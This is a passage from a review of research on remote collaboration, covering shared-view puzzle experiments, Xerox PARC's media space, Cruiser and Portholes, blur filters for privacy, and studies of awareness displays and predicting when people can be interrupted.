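|---|---|---|---|
| Delay (2004) | 12 | Live view / three seconds late / nothing | 52 / 70 / 77 |
| Delay, repeated (2013) | 12 | Live view / three seconds late / nothing | 51 / 69 / 75 |
| Rotation (2013) | 32 | Same way round as the worker's / rotated | 37 / 86 |
| Snapshots (2013, same pairs as rotation) | 32 | Live view / still pictures sent by the worker | 50 / 73 |
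| Window size (2013) | 24 | Everything / area of four blocks / area of one block / nothing | 55 / 59 / 68 / 92 |

This time the live view clearly helped, cutting puzzle time by about 30% in both delay experiments. People also talked less with it. In the 2004 study, they used roughly 20 words per puzzle with the live view, 30 with the delayed view and 45 with none. These figures are converted from the reported logarithms and adjusted for how long the puzzle took.

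The shared view was most useful when the blocks were hard to describe. In the 2004 study, some pairs had blocks that slowly changed colour, so a "red" block might be orange by the time the worker looked for it. These pairs benefited most from the shared view. In the 2013 repeat, some pairs had plain blocks and others had tartan ones. Without a view, pairs took much longer with the tartan blocks, but with a live view the difference almost disappeared. An audio link may be enough when every object has a short, unambiguous name.

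Gergle, Millen and colleagues found in *Persistence Matters* that, for pairs using text chat, keeping earlier messages on screen helped most when the instructor couldn't see the work area.

### How late is too late?

A three-second delay removed the benefit of the shared view. In the 2004 study, pairs with the delayed view were not significantly faster than pairs with no shared view. In the repeat, they were 7% faster, but the difference was again not significant.

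But three seconds was much longer than average internet delays at the time, which were between about 100 and 700 milliseconds. In 2006, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell followed up by varying the delay continuously from 60 to 3,300 milliseconds, and found that communication broke down once it exceeded about 950 milliseconds. By that figure, an ordinary connection of the period was good enough for the puzzle.

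Delay causes more trouble in other tasks. Gergle's (2006) dissertation, *The Value of Shared Visual Information for Task-Oriented Collaboration*, describes experiments by Gutwin and colleagues in which two people took objects from a common pile on the screen. With delays above 200 milliseconds, they more often grabbed the same object at once, although their total time barely changed. In Vaghi and colleagues' study of a virtual football game, play was normal with delays up to 150 milliseconds, but at around 500 the players became defensive and started to move, then wait to see what happened. A one-second delay is probably tolerable when people take turns but far too long when they act at the same moment.

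With a delayed view, workers and helpers confirmed their understanding aloud about as rarely as with a live view, and less than half as often as with no view. They seem to have relied on the picture even though it was late. They may have lost time waiting for it to catch up, but the 2004 study did not test this.

### Two things a helper learns by looking

Seeing the work shows people how far a task has progressed and whether a partner has understood them. These two benefits are easy to confuse because one glance can provide both. Gergle and colleagues give the example of a teacher looking over a student's shoulder. If she sees that the student has finished the first stage of a problem, she knows it is time to explain the second. If she sees from the calculations that the student has misunderstood her, she knows to explain the first stage again.

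In the first case she learns the state of the task, so she knows what to say next. This is awareness, or "situation awareness," a term borrowed from Endsley. In the second she learns whether the student understood her, which is grounding. She can see this from the student's work without waiting for an "I see" or "sorry, what?"

Two transcripts from the puzzle with tartan blocks show how this works. In the first, the helper has a live view. She says that the first block has grey lines on the top and brown lines on the left. The worker silently moves a block into the work area. She can see that it is the right one, so she stops describing it and tells him to put it in the "right middle corner". She says "Yeah perfect", asks him to move it up slightly, and starts describing the second block. He moves that one into place too, also silently. (The transcripts don't give anyone's sex, so "she" and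 "he" are only for convenience.)

In the second transcript, the helper can't see what the worker is doing. She describes a block with two big light blue stripes up the sides and royal blue up the middle. The worker starts to describe the block in front of him, and she adds that the background is royal blue. He asks whether it has just one, and she says yes, just one royal blue up the middle. He picks the right block and says "I got it".

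If she could see his workspace, she would now tell him where to put the block. But she can't tell whether "I got it" means that he has understood the description or found the block, so she keeps describing it and mentions two marks going across the middle. "Yeah, I got it," he says again, and she then tells him to put it to the left of the last one. After he does so, he has to say "ok, done" before she knows that she can go on.

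The worker whose helper couldn't see his workspace spoke five times to place one block. He said "I got it" to show that he had understood and "ok, done" to report his progress, both of which the first worker had conveyed by silently moving the block. His words were also weaker evidence than the move. As Gergle and colleagues remark, any teacher knows that students can think they understand an instruction when they don't. A helper who can see the workspace can tell when a block is in the wrong place without relying on the worker's opinion.

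The worker's own screen was the same in every condition, yet the workers' word counts changed more than the helpers' did, so the workers were not speaking only from what they themselves could see. With a live view, the helper was nearly as likely as the worker to announce that a move was right. Without it, the worker usually did so. This fits Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's (1986) principle of least joint effort, since it is easier for the worker to report a move than for the helper to keep asking about it.

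### Building with Lego

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, found much the same with real objects. In each pair, a director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the builder's workspace.

In the video recordings, a builder would hold a block just above the place where it seemed to belong and wait. The director would stop mid-sentence to confirm or correct the position, then go on to the next instruction. Directors rarely interrupted themselves like this when the Lego was hidden. Holding the block is closer to intentional communication than a finished move is, because the builder is using it to ask a question.

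This result comes from different participants, a different task and a different laboratory than the bicycle and puzzle experiments. Its theory is less independent, since Clark was the main developer of the account of grounding that Gergle and colleagues set out to test. But readers can accept the difference in speed without accepting that account.

### Taking away one benefit at a time

The delay experiments can't separate awareness from grounding because delaying the shared view impairs both. The 2013 rotation and window experiments were designed to impair one without the other.

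In the rotation experiment, the helper sometimes saw the worker's area flipped and turned by 45, 90 or 135 degrees. The target pattern was turned in the same way, so the helper could still compare the two and tell whether a block was in the right place, but "to the left" no longer meant the same thing to both people. Pairs took 86 seconds with the turned view instead of 37, a much larger difference than would be expected if the view served only for awareness.

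The helpers' talk also changed as expected. They used fewer expressions such as "to the right of it" and instead used vague ones like "circle round back the other way". One helper said "keep going" seven times while watching the block move around the screen. Remarks about progress, such as "ready for the next one?", did not increase, which suggests that helpers could still follow the task.

However, the 49 seconds don't measure how much the view contributes to grounding. Because the target was turned too, a helper with no view at all would also have said "left" when the worker needed to hear "up". The experiment shows that partners need a common orientation to talk about space, and that a view from the wrong angle doesn't give them one. But a live picture helped more when the views were rotated, presumably because the helper could catch each misunderstanding as it happened.

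The same pairs also tried a version in which the helper saw the work only when the worker pressed a button to send a picture. They took 73 seconds with this version, compared with 50 with the live view. Workers sent about 12 pictures per puzzle when the views were rotated and about 5 when they weren't, so they were clearly trying to help, but the helper had to wait for each picture before correcting anything.

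The window experiment cropped the helper's view to the area of four blocks or of just one. A small window lets the helper check that the worker has picked up the right block, but it hides the rest of the pattern. Pairs were 27% faster with the smallest window than with no view. Enlarging it to four blocks saved another 13%, and showing everything saved a further 8%.

With the smallest window, people talked more about progress ("ok, got it", "ok, done") but did not significantly change their use of spatial terms. One helper asked the worker to "pan across please" to check the finished puzzle. Who controlled the window made no overall difference. But with tartan blocks, a window that automatically followed the worker's mouse pointer worked better than one that somebody had to move, because it always showed which block the worker had just picked up.

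Enlarging the window from one block's area to four saved more time with tartan blocks than with plain ones. If the larger window helped only with awareness, it should have saved as much time with both, so the extra space probably also made it easier to describe where things went. Gergle and colleagues accept this, and they also suggest that grounding mattered more than awareness in their task, because the first small window brought the biggest gain. That ranking seems shaky, because going from no view to a small one restores some awareness as well as most of the grounding. The evidence for two separate benefits is much stronger than the evidence that either one is larger.

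### What the experiments leave out

The experiments are also old. None of them tested augmented reality, in which a helper can draw or point in the worker's field of view, or an AI assistant that watches the task through a camera. Such systems could allow the pointing that the 1996 headset lacked, but we can't estimate from the times above how much time they would save. A worker would still need to know what the helper, human or not, can see at any given moment.

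All of these studies also used tasks with a right answer. The helper knew what a properly fitted brake or a finished puzzle looked like, so she could tell whether the worker had understood by looking at the work. The architect and the nurse are still deciding what their clinic should look like. If the nurse asks the architect to widen the corridor and sees the wall move, she knows that he followed the instruction, but not whether he understood that she needs room for a hospital bed to turn.

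## Always-on video between offices

In the bicycle and puzzle experiments, the two people were already connected when they began. In ordinary work, somebody has to make contact first, and that effort was enough to keep Greenberg and Gutwin from using their own drawing software. In the mid-1980s, researchers at Xerox tried to remove that effort by leaving a connection open all day between two distant workplaces. Cameras, microphones and screens let people see and hear each other without placing a call. The researchers called this arrangement a media space, and they wanted it to give a laboratory in two cities something like a shared corridor.

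### One laboratory in two cities

Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) deliberately split one of its laboratories between Palo Alto, California, and Portland, Oregon. The members were supposed to remain one group and explore whatever technology would help them do so. In *Media Spaces*, Bly, Harrison and Irwin (1993) describe the result from their own experience of using it. Irwin's anthropology dissertation, *Technology, Talk and the Social World* (1991), gives a more detailed record. For it, she took an office at the Portland site and taped what passed over the link between the two sites.

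The link opened in the autumn of 1985. A 40-inch television in each site's common area showed the common area at the other site. A camera stood next to it, along with a small monitor that showed people the picture they were sending. The video went over a dedicated line at 56 kilobits per second, a tiny fraction of what a video call uses now, and the sound went over a separate telephone line that carried sound from only the louder site at any moment. Most offices also had a camera, a microphone and a 13-inch monitor, and a switch at each site could connect any of these rooms to any other.

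But there was only one video connection between the cities. If two people borrowed it for a conversation between their offices, nobody else could hear them, but everyone could see that they were talking and for how long.

To get each other's attention, the members put a toy xylophone beside each common-area microphone and gave each person a tune for callers to play. Many never learned the tunes, and when nobody answered, the caller couldn't tell whether the person was away or hadn't heard. Lizzi had roughly the same difficulty with her unanswered e-mail. The members ended up using the xylophone as a general doorbell.

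### What people saw and did

According to Bly and colleagues, the most powerful use of the link was probably "peripheral awareness" of the other site. Many people kept the other site's common area on their office monitors while they worked. They used the link to ask "is John around?", to say good morning and good night, and sometimes to connect two offices late in the evening for company. The laboratory held its weekly lunch and its Christmas party at both sites over the link. Mingling over drinks was impossible at the party, but charades worked quite well.

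The laboratory had installed the link for meetings, but at first people mainly used it for chance encounters. In one, a chat about a vacation in Portland drew in someone in Palo Alto and turned into a long discussion of how to arrange equipment for eye contact. *Evaluating Video as a Technology for Informal Communication* (Fish, Kraut and colleagues, 1992) cites usage data showing that over 70% of contacts between the sites were short, casual drop-ins, and adds that most of these would not have happened without the link. This is plausible given the distance, but it is a judgement, because nobody observed the same group without the link.

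Irwin taped 14 days of activity over the link more than a year after it opened, when the novelty had worn off. She excluded the days with the most and the least conversation, then chose a day that members called typical for close analysis. In a little over eight hours that day, people in the two cities talked to each other for 59 minutes. Gaps of more than a minute with nothing to see or hear totaled only about two hours, and the longest were at lunchtime. But most of the activity visible from Portland was one person working for more than three and a half hours in an office that happened to be in the camera's range.

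Over all 14 days, Irwin counted 54 conversations between the sites, or about four a day. Most were brief, as the drop-in figure suggests, with 33 lasting less than five and a half minutes. Eight lasted between 58 minutes and 1.8 hours, and together they must have taken up more than half of the total talking time.

People also used the link unevenly. Of the roughly 20 participants, four at each site regularly kept their office monitors tuned to it, and others watched now and then. One person insisted on an office as far as possible from the common area to avoid the noise. Irwin could not say how many people were watching at any moment, because that would have required taping every office.

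People also used the link more when they had joint work to do. In the first week of taping, a team writing a new programming language met almost daily. In the second week, its members had just returned from a conference and did little together across the sites. Irwin found that people were much more likely to call someone they knew well and shared a project with. The open link made such conversations easier, but there is little evidence that it created new working relationships.

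Bly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the group remained a single community, and mention that people regularly said "we" when referring to both sites. This is weak evidence, because Irwin reports that members made an explicit effort to avoid "them" and "us". The group had also been close before the split and had made most decisions by consensus. Bly and colleagues acknowledge that the same people "developed, owned and used" the media space, and that they don't know how it would work in a larger organisation or among people who know each other less well.

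### Colleagues in view, work out of view

The link showed people much better than it showed their work. Members often pointed a camera at a sheet of paper or a whiteboard to show a drawing, but they also wanted to work on it together. Margrethe Olson and Sara Bly, who studied the laboratory over three years, also stressed this limitation.

Fish and colleagues concluded that partners in a discussion need a space where both can see and handle the things they are discussing. The video link was adequate for building a shared context across the two sites, "but just barely". The laboratory later built several prototypes for drawing together at a distance but never integrated them with the media space.

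Knowing that a colleague is around is different from workspace awareness in Gutwin and Greenberg's sense. With a media space, the accountant could have seen her colleague at his desk at nine in the evening, but she wouldn't have seen him delete two rows.

In meetings, the telephone line carried sound from only one site at a time, so people couldn't murmur agreement or interrupt smoothly, and they learned to mime that they wanted to speak. During one early meeting that mostly concerned Palo Alto, the Portland members quietly stepped out of camera range and left. The Palo Alto members saw an empty sofa and thought their colleagues were rude. In a shared room, a sidelong glance or a muttered apology would have excused their exit.

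Xerox closed the Portland site in January 1988. The Palo Alto members kept their media space even though their offices were now close together, so they evidently liked it, though they were also studying it.

### Cruising for a conversation

Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies, tried linking common rooms and individual offices by video. *The VideoWindow system in informal communications* (1990) describes VideoWindow, which linked common rooms. Fish and colleagues reviewed trials in research laboratories and said that video could lead to spontaneous conversations, but fewer than when people share a building.

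Cruiser, a video system for offices, imitated a walk down a corridor instead of keeping a connection open all the time. A "cruise" opened sound and video to a colleague's office for about three seconds, and the connection then closed unless one of the two chose to continue. Users could name the colleague or let the system pick one. A "glance" gave about one second of video without sound. In an "autocruise", the system itself connected two people at random, as if they had met in the hallway.

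In the summer of 1990, 11 student interns and 12 of the senior researchers supervising them used Cruiser for four weeks. Fish and colleagues had chosen these 23 people at random from about 50 volunteers. The table shows what happened to the calls that could become conversations.

| How the call began | Calls | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A user called a named colleague | 1,015 | 54% |
| A user let the system pick someone | 67 | 18% |
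| The system connected two people unasked | 236 | 3% |

The 3% is about seven conversations in four weeks. It excludes greetings exchanged before the three seconds ran out, and most corridor encounters might be no more than a greeting. When Fish and colleagues asked users what they disliked most about Cruiser, 40% mentioned autocruises.

People used the rest of the system, though five of the 23 had more or less stopped by the second week. Those who kept using it made four or five calls per working day, about as many as people typically make by telephone. The median call lasted 62 seconds. Users estimated that their latest Cruiser conversation had lasted about 4 minutes and their latest face-to-face conversation with the same person about 36 minutes. They had solved problems in 48% of the Cruiser conversations and 86% of the face-to-face ones. Ninety per cent complained that they couldn't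 share what they were working on. One supervisor called a student who was stuck on a program, talked briefly, then walked to her office to look at the screen with her.

Some people used the system more like a media space, in two ways. Some pairs left their offices connected for long periods while each worked alone, and occasionally asked each other a question. Others connected to an empty office and worked until its owner came back, which Fish and colleagues call an "ambush". Users glanced into offices most often early in the morning, after lunch and at weekends, when they were least sure who was in.

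Bellcore was testing its own invention, and three of the four evaluators had designed it. But the participants were not the designers, and the call figures come from system logs, so this evidence is firmer than the Palo Alto anecdotes. Four weeks is a short time for habits to form, and a given participant didn't know over half of the other users well enough to call them even once.

### A still picture every few minutes

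Portholes displayed small still images of offices and common areas at PARC and at EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, England, and updated them every few minutes. It didn't require a live connection, and nobody had to answer a call. Viewers could click on a picture of someone's office to e-mail them, and one version could also play short recorded messages. Because still images need far less capacity than live video, Portholes could run over an ordinary data network between continents.

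Dourish and Bly report that Portholes had 22 users, 10 at PARC and 12 in Cambridge. They asked 15 of them to note their use over three days, and 11 replied. Ten of the 11 had used it at least a few times a day.

Users talked about people they had "seen" that day across the Atlantic. People in Cambridge noticed that someone at PARC was working late night after night, and so kept up with the progress of his dissertation. A student at PARC felt he knew colleagues he had never met. One Saturday, a PARC worker saw somebody come into the Cambridge office and wrote "I see you". The person replied that it was nice not to be completely alone.

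The practical uses often involved colleagues in the same building. People checked whether a colleague was in before walking over, or saw that he had a visitor and waited until after lunch. Others complained that the window took up too much of the screen, that they couldn't tell when a picture had been taken, and that not much happened. With a new image only every few minutes, one user was "not too motivated to use it".

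Dourish and Bly say that informal communication between the sites increased, but they give no counts, and they were testing the system on themselves and their colleagues. According to their server's records, people were still using Portholes regularly four months after the questionnaire. It seems to have been an easy way to find out who was around, and some users clearly enjoyed the company. It is unclear whether it helped anyone work together across the Atlantic, since most users had few dealings with the other site anyway.

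### Why an open link is not a corridor

Two people who meet in a corridor usually see each other coming. Each can check whether the other looks busy, and either can avoid eye contact and walk on without rejecting the other. One user said, "There is no half way with CRUISER." A face suddenly filled the screen, often with a ring, as if the person were already at speaking distance. One of the two then had to issue a command to keep talking, so doing nothing felt like a rejection.

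This explanation comes mainly from interviews, and there are more ordinary reasons why autocruises failed. Both people had to be in, notice the call and want to talk at that moment. The table gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. People accepted 18% of calls when one of them had asked for a random partner and 3% when neither had, so it helped if at least one person wanted to talk. Acceptance rose to 54% when the caller chose the partner. But people who meet in a corridor can also be unwilling to talk or badly matched, and they pass each other without embarrassment.

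When the link stays open, as it did at PARC, nobody appears suddenly, but people still have trouble getting each other's attention. Heath and Luff analysed recordings of colleagues working through audio and video links, mostly pairs connected for a few weeks. A person would start with a small gesture to get the other's attention. The other often missed it, so the gestures grew larger, sometimes ending in waving and funny faces. Looks were often missed too. Gaze and gesture help people manage who speaks and when in face-to-face conversation, but they were much less effective on a screen.

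Gaver (1992), in *The Affordances of Media Spaces for Collaboration*, traces such failures to the equipment. A camera shows well under a quarter of its surroundings, often closer to an eighth, and the picture fills little of the viewer's field of vision. A wider lens shows more of the room but loses detail. The viewer can't lean sideways to see who is standing beside the desk, or step closer to read a page. Movement on a flat screen also doesn't seem to enter the viewer's own space, so it is easy to miss from the corner of the eye.

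Gaver points out that people on video can assume less about what their partner sees. Across a table, if the nurse can see the architect's eyes, he can see hers. Over video, the camera and the screen are separate, so she may be watching him when he can't see her at all. Even when both are on screen, she can't tell from her own view what her gesture looks like on his screen. Each may be aware of the other, but they lack mutual knowledge of what both can see, much like the workers and helpers with the bicycle camera. Some experienced users at EuroPARC looked into the camera during conversations to seem to meet their partner's eyes, which meant they had to stop looking at the partner.

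Gaver based his account on an analysis of the medium, not an experiment. One remedy he suggests is to let viewers move the remote camera, and his colleagues drove one around on a radio-controlled model car. But Bly and colleagues had found remotely controlled cameras not very useful. People were disturbed to see a camera in their own office move by itself, felt more watched than with a fixed one, and had difficulty staying in the picture.

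The one-sidedness of video can also be useful. People can glance at a screen to see whether a colleague is in without interrupting them, which is hard to do from a doorway, though it makes spying possible too. Similarly, a wave that an office mate doesn't notice doesn't disturb them. Heath and Luff likewise argued that such asymmetries might help some kinds of collaborative work.

### Is a corridor the right comparison?

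In *Your Place or Mine?*, Dourish, Adler and colleagues object that most studies compare video with face-to-face conversation and end before people have adapted to video. Two of them had kept their offices connected by sound and video for over three years, and the other two for almost two years. They regard such a link as a new social space with its own habits, and their own links also drew in people who worked nearby. By this standard, gestures missed over a few weeks are weak evidence of what two office mates will do after a year.

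They have a point about time, since Cruiser's trial lasted four weeks and many of Heath and Luff's recordings came from connections of similar length. But their own evidence is anecdotes from two pairs of media-space researchers writing about themselves. They looked for comparable cases at four prominent laboratories and learned of six other long-term connections, none quite like theirs. Some had no sound, some lasted months instead of years, and some joined common areas. Very few of their colleagues had chosen a permanent two-way link, even after many years with the equipment on their desks.

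In *From Video-mediated Communication to Technologies for Collaboration* (1995), Heath, Luff and Sellen concluded that the virtual workplace "has failed to achieve its early promise". They blamed designers' impoverished idea of collaborative work. Much of the evidence above supports them. People could usually find each other and say hello, but they had to walk down the hall to look at the same program or use the same blackboard. Heath and Luff's research group has since made a similar complaint on King's College London's *Media space and video mediated interaction* page, writing that Zoom, Teams and Skype mainly show people's heads and shoulders and give limited access to the objects around them.

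## Blurred video and availability displays: costs to privacy and attention

An always-on camera shows colleagues who is around, but it also shows whatever else happens in front of it and gives them one more thing to watch. Hudson and Smith (1996), in *Techniques for Addressing Fundamental Privacy and Disruption Tradeoffs in Awareness Support Systems*, described these problems as two trade-offs. When more information leaves someone's office, colleagues can know more about that person, but the person has less privacy. Colleagues' own work is also more likely to be disturbed as they receive more information.

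They thought that no system could avoid these trade-offs entirely, but that a designer could do much better by choosing carefully which information to send. Hudson had a practical interest in this because he often worked at home at odd hours, sometimes getting out of bed to fix a bug, and did not want a live camera there.

### Four ways to send less

Hudson and Smith built the "shadow view" for the home. Colleagues see a still photograph of the room, taken when it was empty. About every ten seconds, a computer in the room compares the camera's latest picture with the previous one, in squares of eight by eight pixels. It sends out the position of each square that has changed enough, and that square darkens in the colleagues' copy of the photograph. The dark squares fade over about a minute. Someone who walks in and sits down leaves a trail from the door to the chair, darkest at the chair.

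The live picture never leaves the room, so nobody can intercept it. Colleagues can tell that somebody is there, roughly where, and often whether the person is at the computer. They can't see a face or clothes, and when someone works from home, they can't be sure whether the shadow is that person or a visiting relative. The squares that make up the shadow may have been too small, though, because an outstretched arm showed up as an arm-shaped patch.

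Hudson and Smith treated sound in a similar way. Their software takes a sample of someone's speech, cuts out the pauses and mixes it with itself until it sounds like many copies of that person talking at once. It then plays this murmur louder and softer in time with the live microphone. Listeners can't make out any words, but in a small pilot they could usually tell who was speaking. They can also hear when the person talks and for how long.

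The "synthetic group photo" is meant to save attention. Ten live video windows would fill a screen, so the software arranges still portraits in rows, with close collaborators large at the front and everyone else smaller behind. Each person's portrait appears when they are in and disappears when they leave. One such picture held over 100 people. The photo shows who is present but not what they are doing.

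The last technique, "When did Keith leave?", also saves attention, but Hudson and Smith warn that it does not preserve privacy and may not suit every situation. It keeps a camera picture whenever about a fifth of the image has changed, and shows the latest five pictures above a graph of the past two hours' movement. Someone who finds an empty chair can see when the person left and whether he took his coat. An early version helped Hudson and Smith avoid many missed calls when they were working several thousand miles apart.

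### How much blur is enough in an office?

Hudson and Smith had only anecdotes about how well their filters worked. Boyle, Edwards and Greenberg (2000), in *The Effects of Filtered Video on Awareness and Privacy*, knew of one earlier evaluation, by Zhao and Stasko, who showed people five-second clips through four filters. Viewers recognised the activity more than 90% of the time with every filter except the shadow view, but Zhao and Stasko did not examine whether the filters protected privacy.

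Boyle and colleagues tested two filters at nine strengths each. The blur filter replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels around it. The mosaic filter, often used to hide faces on television news, divides the picture into rectangles and gives each a single colour. Twenty students each watched one of five office scenes, such as a man eating crisps at his desk or people chatting in a coffee room. They started with the strongest filtering (level 1) and ended with the clear picture (level 10), noting what they could make out at each level. Then they imagined being the main person in the scene and rated how well each level would protect their privacy.

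| What viewers could tell | Blur: from level | Mosaic: from level |
|---|---|---|
| How many people there were | 3 | 5 |
| Roughly what someone was doing | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| How busy someone looked | 5 | 6 |
| Details of what someone was doing | 5–7 | 7–8 |
| Whether someone was a man or a woman | 6–7 | about 7 |
| *Clearest level that still felt private* | *5* | *6* |

At blur level 5, viewers could see the basic activity and were willing to judge how busy the person was, while the scene still felt reasonably private. The mosaic filter left less room for error because viewers went from seeing very little to seeing nearly everything within a level or two. Nine of the ten people who saw the blur said they would leave a filtered video link on, compared with six of the ten who saw the mosaic.

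This is weak evidence for a safe filter setting. With five scenes and two filters, only about two people saw each combination, and their answers varied a lot. The "busy" row also shows when viewers were willing to judge, whether or not they were right. Boyle and colleagues called the balance precarious. None of their scenes contained anything embarrassing.

### Blur at home

*Blur Filtration Fails to Preserve Privacy for Home-Based Video Conferencing* (Neustaedter, Greenberg and Boyle, 2006) added the embarrassing scenes. Its 20 adult participants, half of whom had worked from home, imagined a close colleague who worked at home two days a week in a room that doubled as a spare bedroom. Actors played the colleague in five scenes. As before, participants watched each scene at ten levels, from very blurred to clear. They then put themselves in the colleague's place and chose the level at which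 they would let a co-worker see them, or chose to turn the camera off.

| Scene | Participants who turned the camera off |
|---|---|
| Working at a computer | 5% |
| Picking one's nose | 15% |
| Working without a shirt | 20% |
| Kissing a partner | 35% |
| Undressed, then putting on underwear | 45% |

Most participants first recognised who was there, what they were doing and what they were wearing somewhere between levels 3 and 5. Only levels 1 and 2 made every scene feel unthreatening. So no level both showed what was going on and protected the person in all five scenes. Blur was effective for the scene of someone simply working, which agrees with the office study.

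The home viewers could recognise things when the video was two or three levels blurrier than the office viewers could manage. Neustaedter and colleagues attributed this to sharper original video, so a given amount of blur may protect people less as cameras improve.

Participants had seen each scene clearly before they chose a blur level for it. A real home worker has to choose before knowing who will walk in, so the experiment favored blur in this respect. Its scenes were less favorable to blur, since few people undress in front of their work camera. Neustaedter and colleagues reply that a single accident, or the fear of one, can be enough to make someone stop using the system.

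Many participants also didn't trust the filter and worried that the camera might still be sending a clear picture. Neustaedter and colleagues expect people to mistrust the shadow view too, even though it would have hidden every act in their scenes. They didn't test this expectation. Thirteen of the 20 participants said they would use blurred video at an office and nine at home, mostly with conditions. One woman would have accepted it but thought her husband wouldn't.

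Showing more of what people are doing can sometimes reduce interruptions. Neustaedter and colleagues give the example of a coworker who sees that someone is reading intently and may therefore leave them alone. Roecker and Magerkurth (2007) go further and dispute that the trade-offs are fundamental, blaming designers for neglecting basic aspects of the design. But seeing someone read prevents an interruption only if the coworker understands what she sees and cares about not interrupting.

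### Watching a partner's workload

Dabbish and Kraut (2008), in *Awareness Displays and Social Motivation for Coordinating Communication*, tested both conditions with a game for two players in separate rooms. The asker tries to identify a picture as the black squares covering it gradually disappear. The helper can see the whole picture but is busy with a video game, using a stretcher to catch people who jump from a building. Each yes-or-no question the asker sends covers the helper's screen until the helper answers it.

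Every asker played with three displays. One showed nothing about the helper, one showed an icon for each person currently falling, and one showed a small live copy of the helper's screen.

In the first experiment, with 36 pairs, both the icons and the live copy helped. The chance that somebody was falling when a question arrived was 75% without a display and just over 40% with either one. Helpers saved about 71% of the jumpers without a display and 75% with either one. But askers took 121 seconds to identify a picture when they had the live copy, compared with 105 seconds with the icons and 110 without a display. Some askers with the live copy made up elaborate rules, such as waiting until the jumpers were at the top of a bounce, which did not measurably help the helpers.

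Dabbish and Kraut had also tried, with little success, to make half of these askers feel that they and their helper were a team. In their first report, *Awareness Displays and Interruption in Teams* (2003), they wrote that askers were motivated to use the displays whether or not they shared rewards with the helper. This is weak evidence that people are considerate, because these askers earned nothing for speed and so lost nothing by waiting for a quiet moment.

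The second experiment, with 33 pairs, gave askers a reason not to wait by rewarding them for speed. Each question now stayed on the helper's screen for at least five seconds, long enough for the helper to lose one jumper on average. Half the askers received rewards based on the average of both players' scores, wore the same jersey as the helper and had a friendly online chat with someone they believed was the helper. The other half received rewards only for their own score. All the helpers believed they were on a team, so any difference between the groups came from the askers.

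| What the asker's reward depended on | Jumpers saved, no display | Jumpers saved, icons | Jumpers saved, live copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' scores | 53% | 59% | 63% |
| The asker's own score | 50% | 53% | 54% |

The displays significantly improved the helpers' results only when the askers shared the reward. Askers who did not share it interrupted helpers at equally busy moments with or without a display. Yet about 60% of askers in both groups said they had used the displays to time their questions, so self-reports are poor evidence of whether people time their interruptions considerately.

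Dabbish and Kraut also cite a study at IBM in which employees took a signal that a colleague was "extremely busy" to mean it was a good time to interrupt, presumably because it showed that the colleague was at her desk.

They conclude that a simple display is as useful as a detailed one. Among askers with shared rewards, helpers did slightly better with the live copy than with the icons, but the difference was not significant, and 33 pairs are too few to prove that the two are equal. The game also suits a simple display unusually well, because the number of people falling is nearly all there is to know about the helper's workload. In the dealing room that Heath and Luff observed, a colleague was unavailable because of a mouthful of lunch, which a count of tasks would not show.

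The case for simplicity is stronger for the asker's attention. *Controlling Interruptions* (Dabbish and Kraut, 2004) reports eye-tracking data from 21 of the pairs in the second experiment. Askers spent 19% of their viewing time on the live copy, 16% on the icons, and 17% on the same part of the screen when it showed no display, so the icons took no extra attention. Each look at the live copy also lasted longer. The extra watching did not make askers slower or less accurate in this experiment, so only the first experiment shows that it harmed their work.

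### Can a computer tell who is busy?

In an office, software has to estimate how busy someone is from indirect signs. For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four senior university administrators. About twice an hour, when prompted by a computer, each administrator rated how interruptible they were on a five-point scale. Of the 672 ratings, 32% were "highly non-interruptible".

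Forty other people then watched clips of the 15 or 30 seconds before these questions and guessed the ratings. They guessed the exact rating 31% of the time, barely better than the 29% they would have got by always choosing the most common answer. On the easier task of separating "highly non-interruptible" moments from all others, they were right 76.9% of the time, and a statistical model was right 82.4% of the time.

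These figures are less impressive compared with simple guessing. Always answering "not highly non-interruptible" would have been correct for 71% of the clips and 68% of the model's data. The two percentages differ because the judges saw only some of the moments. So the judges avoided about a fifth of the mistakes this guess would make, and the model avoided a little under half.

Fogarty and colleagues built the model without real sensors. Instead, people marked events in the recordings that a sensor could plausibly detect, such as a visitor sitting down or someone using a mouse. The 30 most informative signs all concerned talking or the telephone. This fits the everyday courtesy of not interrupting people who are talking, though the scoring strengthened the pattern somewhat. When an administrator didn't answer within 30 seconds, usually because of a telephone call or a visitor, Fogarty and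 colleagues counted the moment as "highly non-interruptible". These moments made up a quarter of that category.

Fogarty, Hudson and Lai later showed that real sensors were accurate enough to run such models. According to Microsoft's *Constructing and Evaluating Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, the abstract of a talk by Fogarty, an ordinary laptop with no extra sensors could identify the worst moments to interrupt someone better than human observers could. But the original recordings came from only four people with similar jobs, who almost never closed their office doors, so software trained on them might do badly with programmers or nurses.

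The human judges also tended to overestimate how interruptible people were. About half of their ratings were more interruptible than the person's own report, and only 19% were less. Fogarty and colleagues suspect self-interest, because they had asked the judges to imagine being about to interrupt. In real life, a visitor at the door can still notice that the person hasn't looked up, and leave.

### When the viewer is an employer

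Designers have offered three main protections against unwanted watching, and each depends on who is watching.

Reciprocity means that anyone who can see you can also be seen by you. Nanana, a prototype by Boyle and colleagues, always filters both people's pictures to the same degree. The pictures get clearer when either person moves close to the camera, but become fully clear only when both are close. Among equals, this discourages staring. Hudson and Smith object that reciprocity makes every room public, including a home office, and that a quick look around could change the screens of a whole row of colleagues. Reciprocity protects people even less from an employer, because an employee who can see her manager on screen still can't discipline him for taking a long lunch. And if software stores the video for later review, she can't see whoever reviews it.

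Control means that people decide what others see. Participants in the home study wanted to choose the room and the camera angle, to see what their colleague saw, and to switch the camera off. Nanana lets people block the picture by putting a hand over the camera. But a switch protects people only if they can use it without explaining why. Neustaedter and colleagues acknowledge that people with power may make others take part, either by ordering them to or by making it clear that they are expected to. They call blur "a false safeguard" for workers in this position.

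A display allows plausible deniability if it is vague enough that someone can ignore a call without the caller knowing why. The pictures in Portholes were often minutes old, so a person who appeared to be at his desk might have just left. Nanana allows less deniability, because the other person sees the palm of a hand and knows that somebody has deliberately blocked the view. "When did Keith leave?" allows almost none. An employer may not accept vagueness, and can ask an employee to account for every gap in the record.

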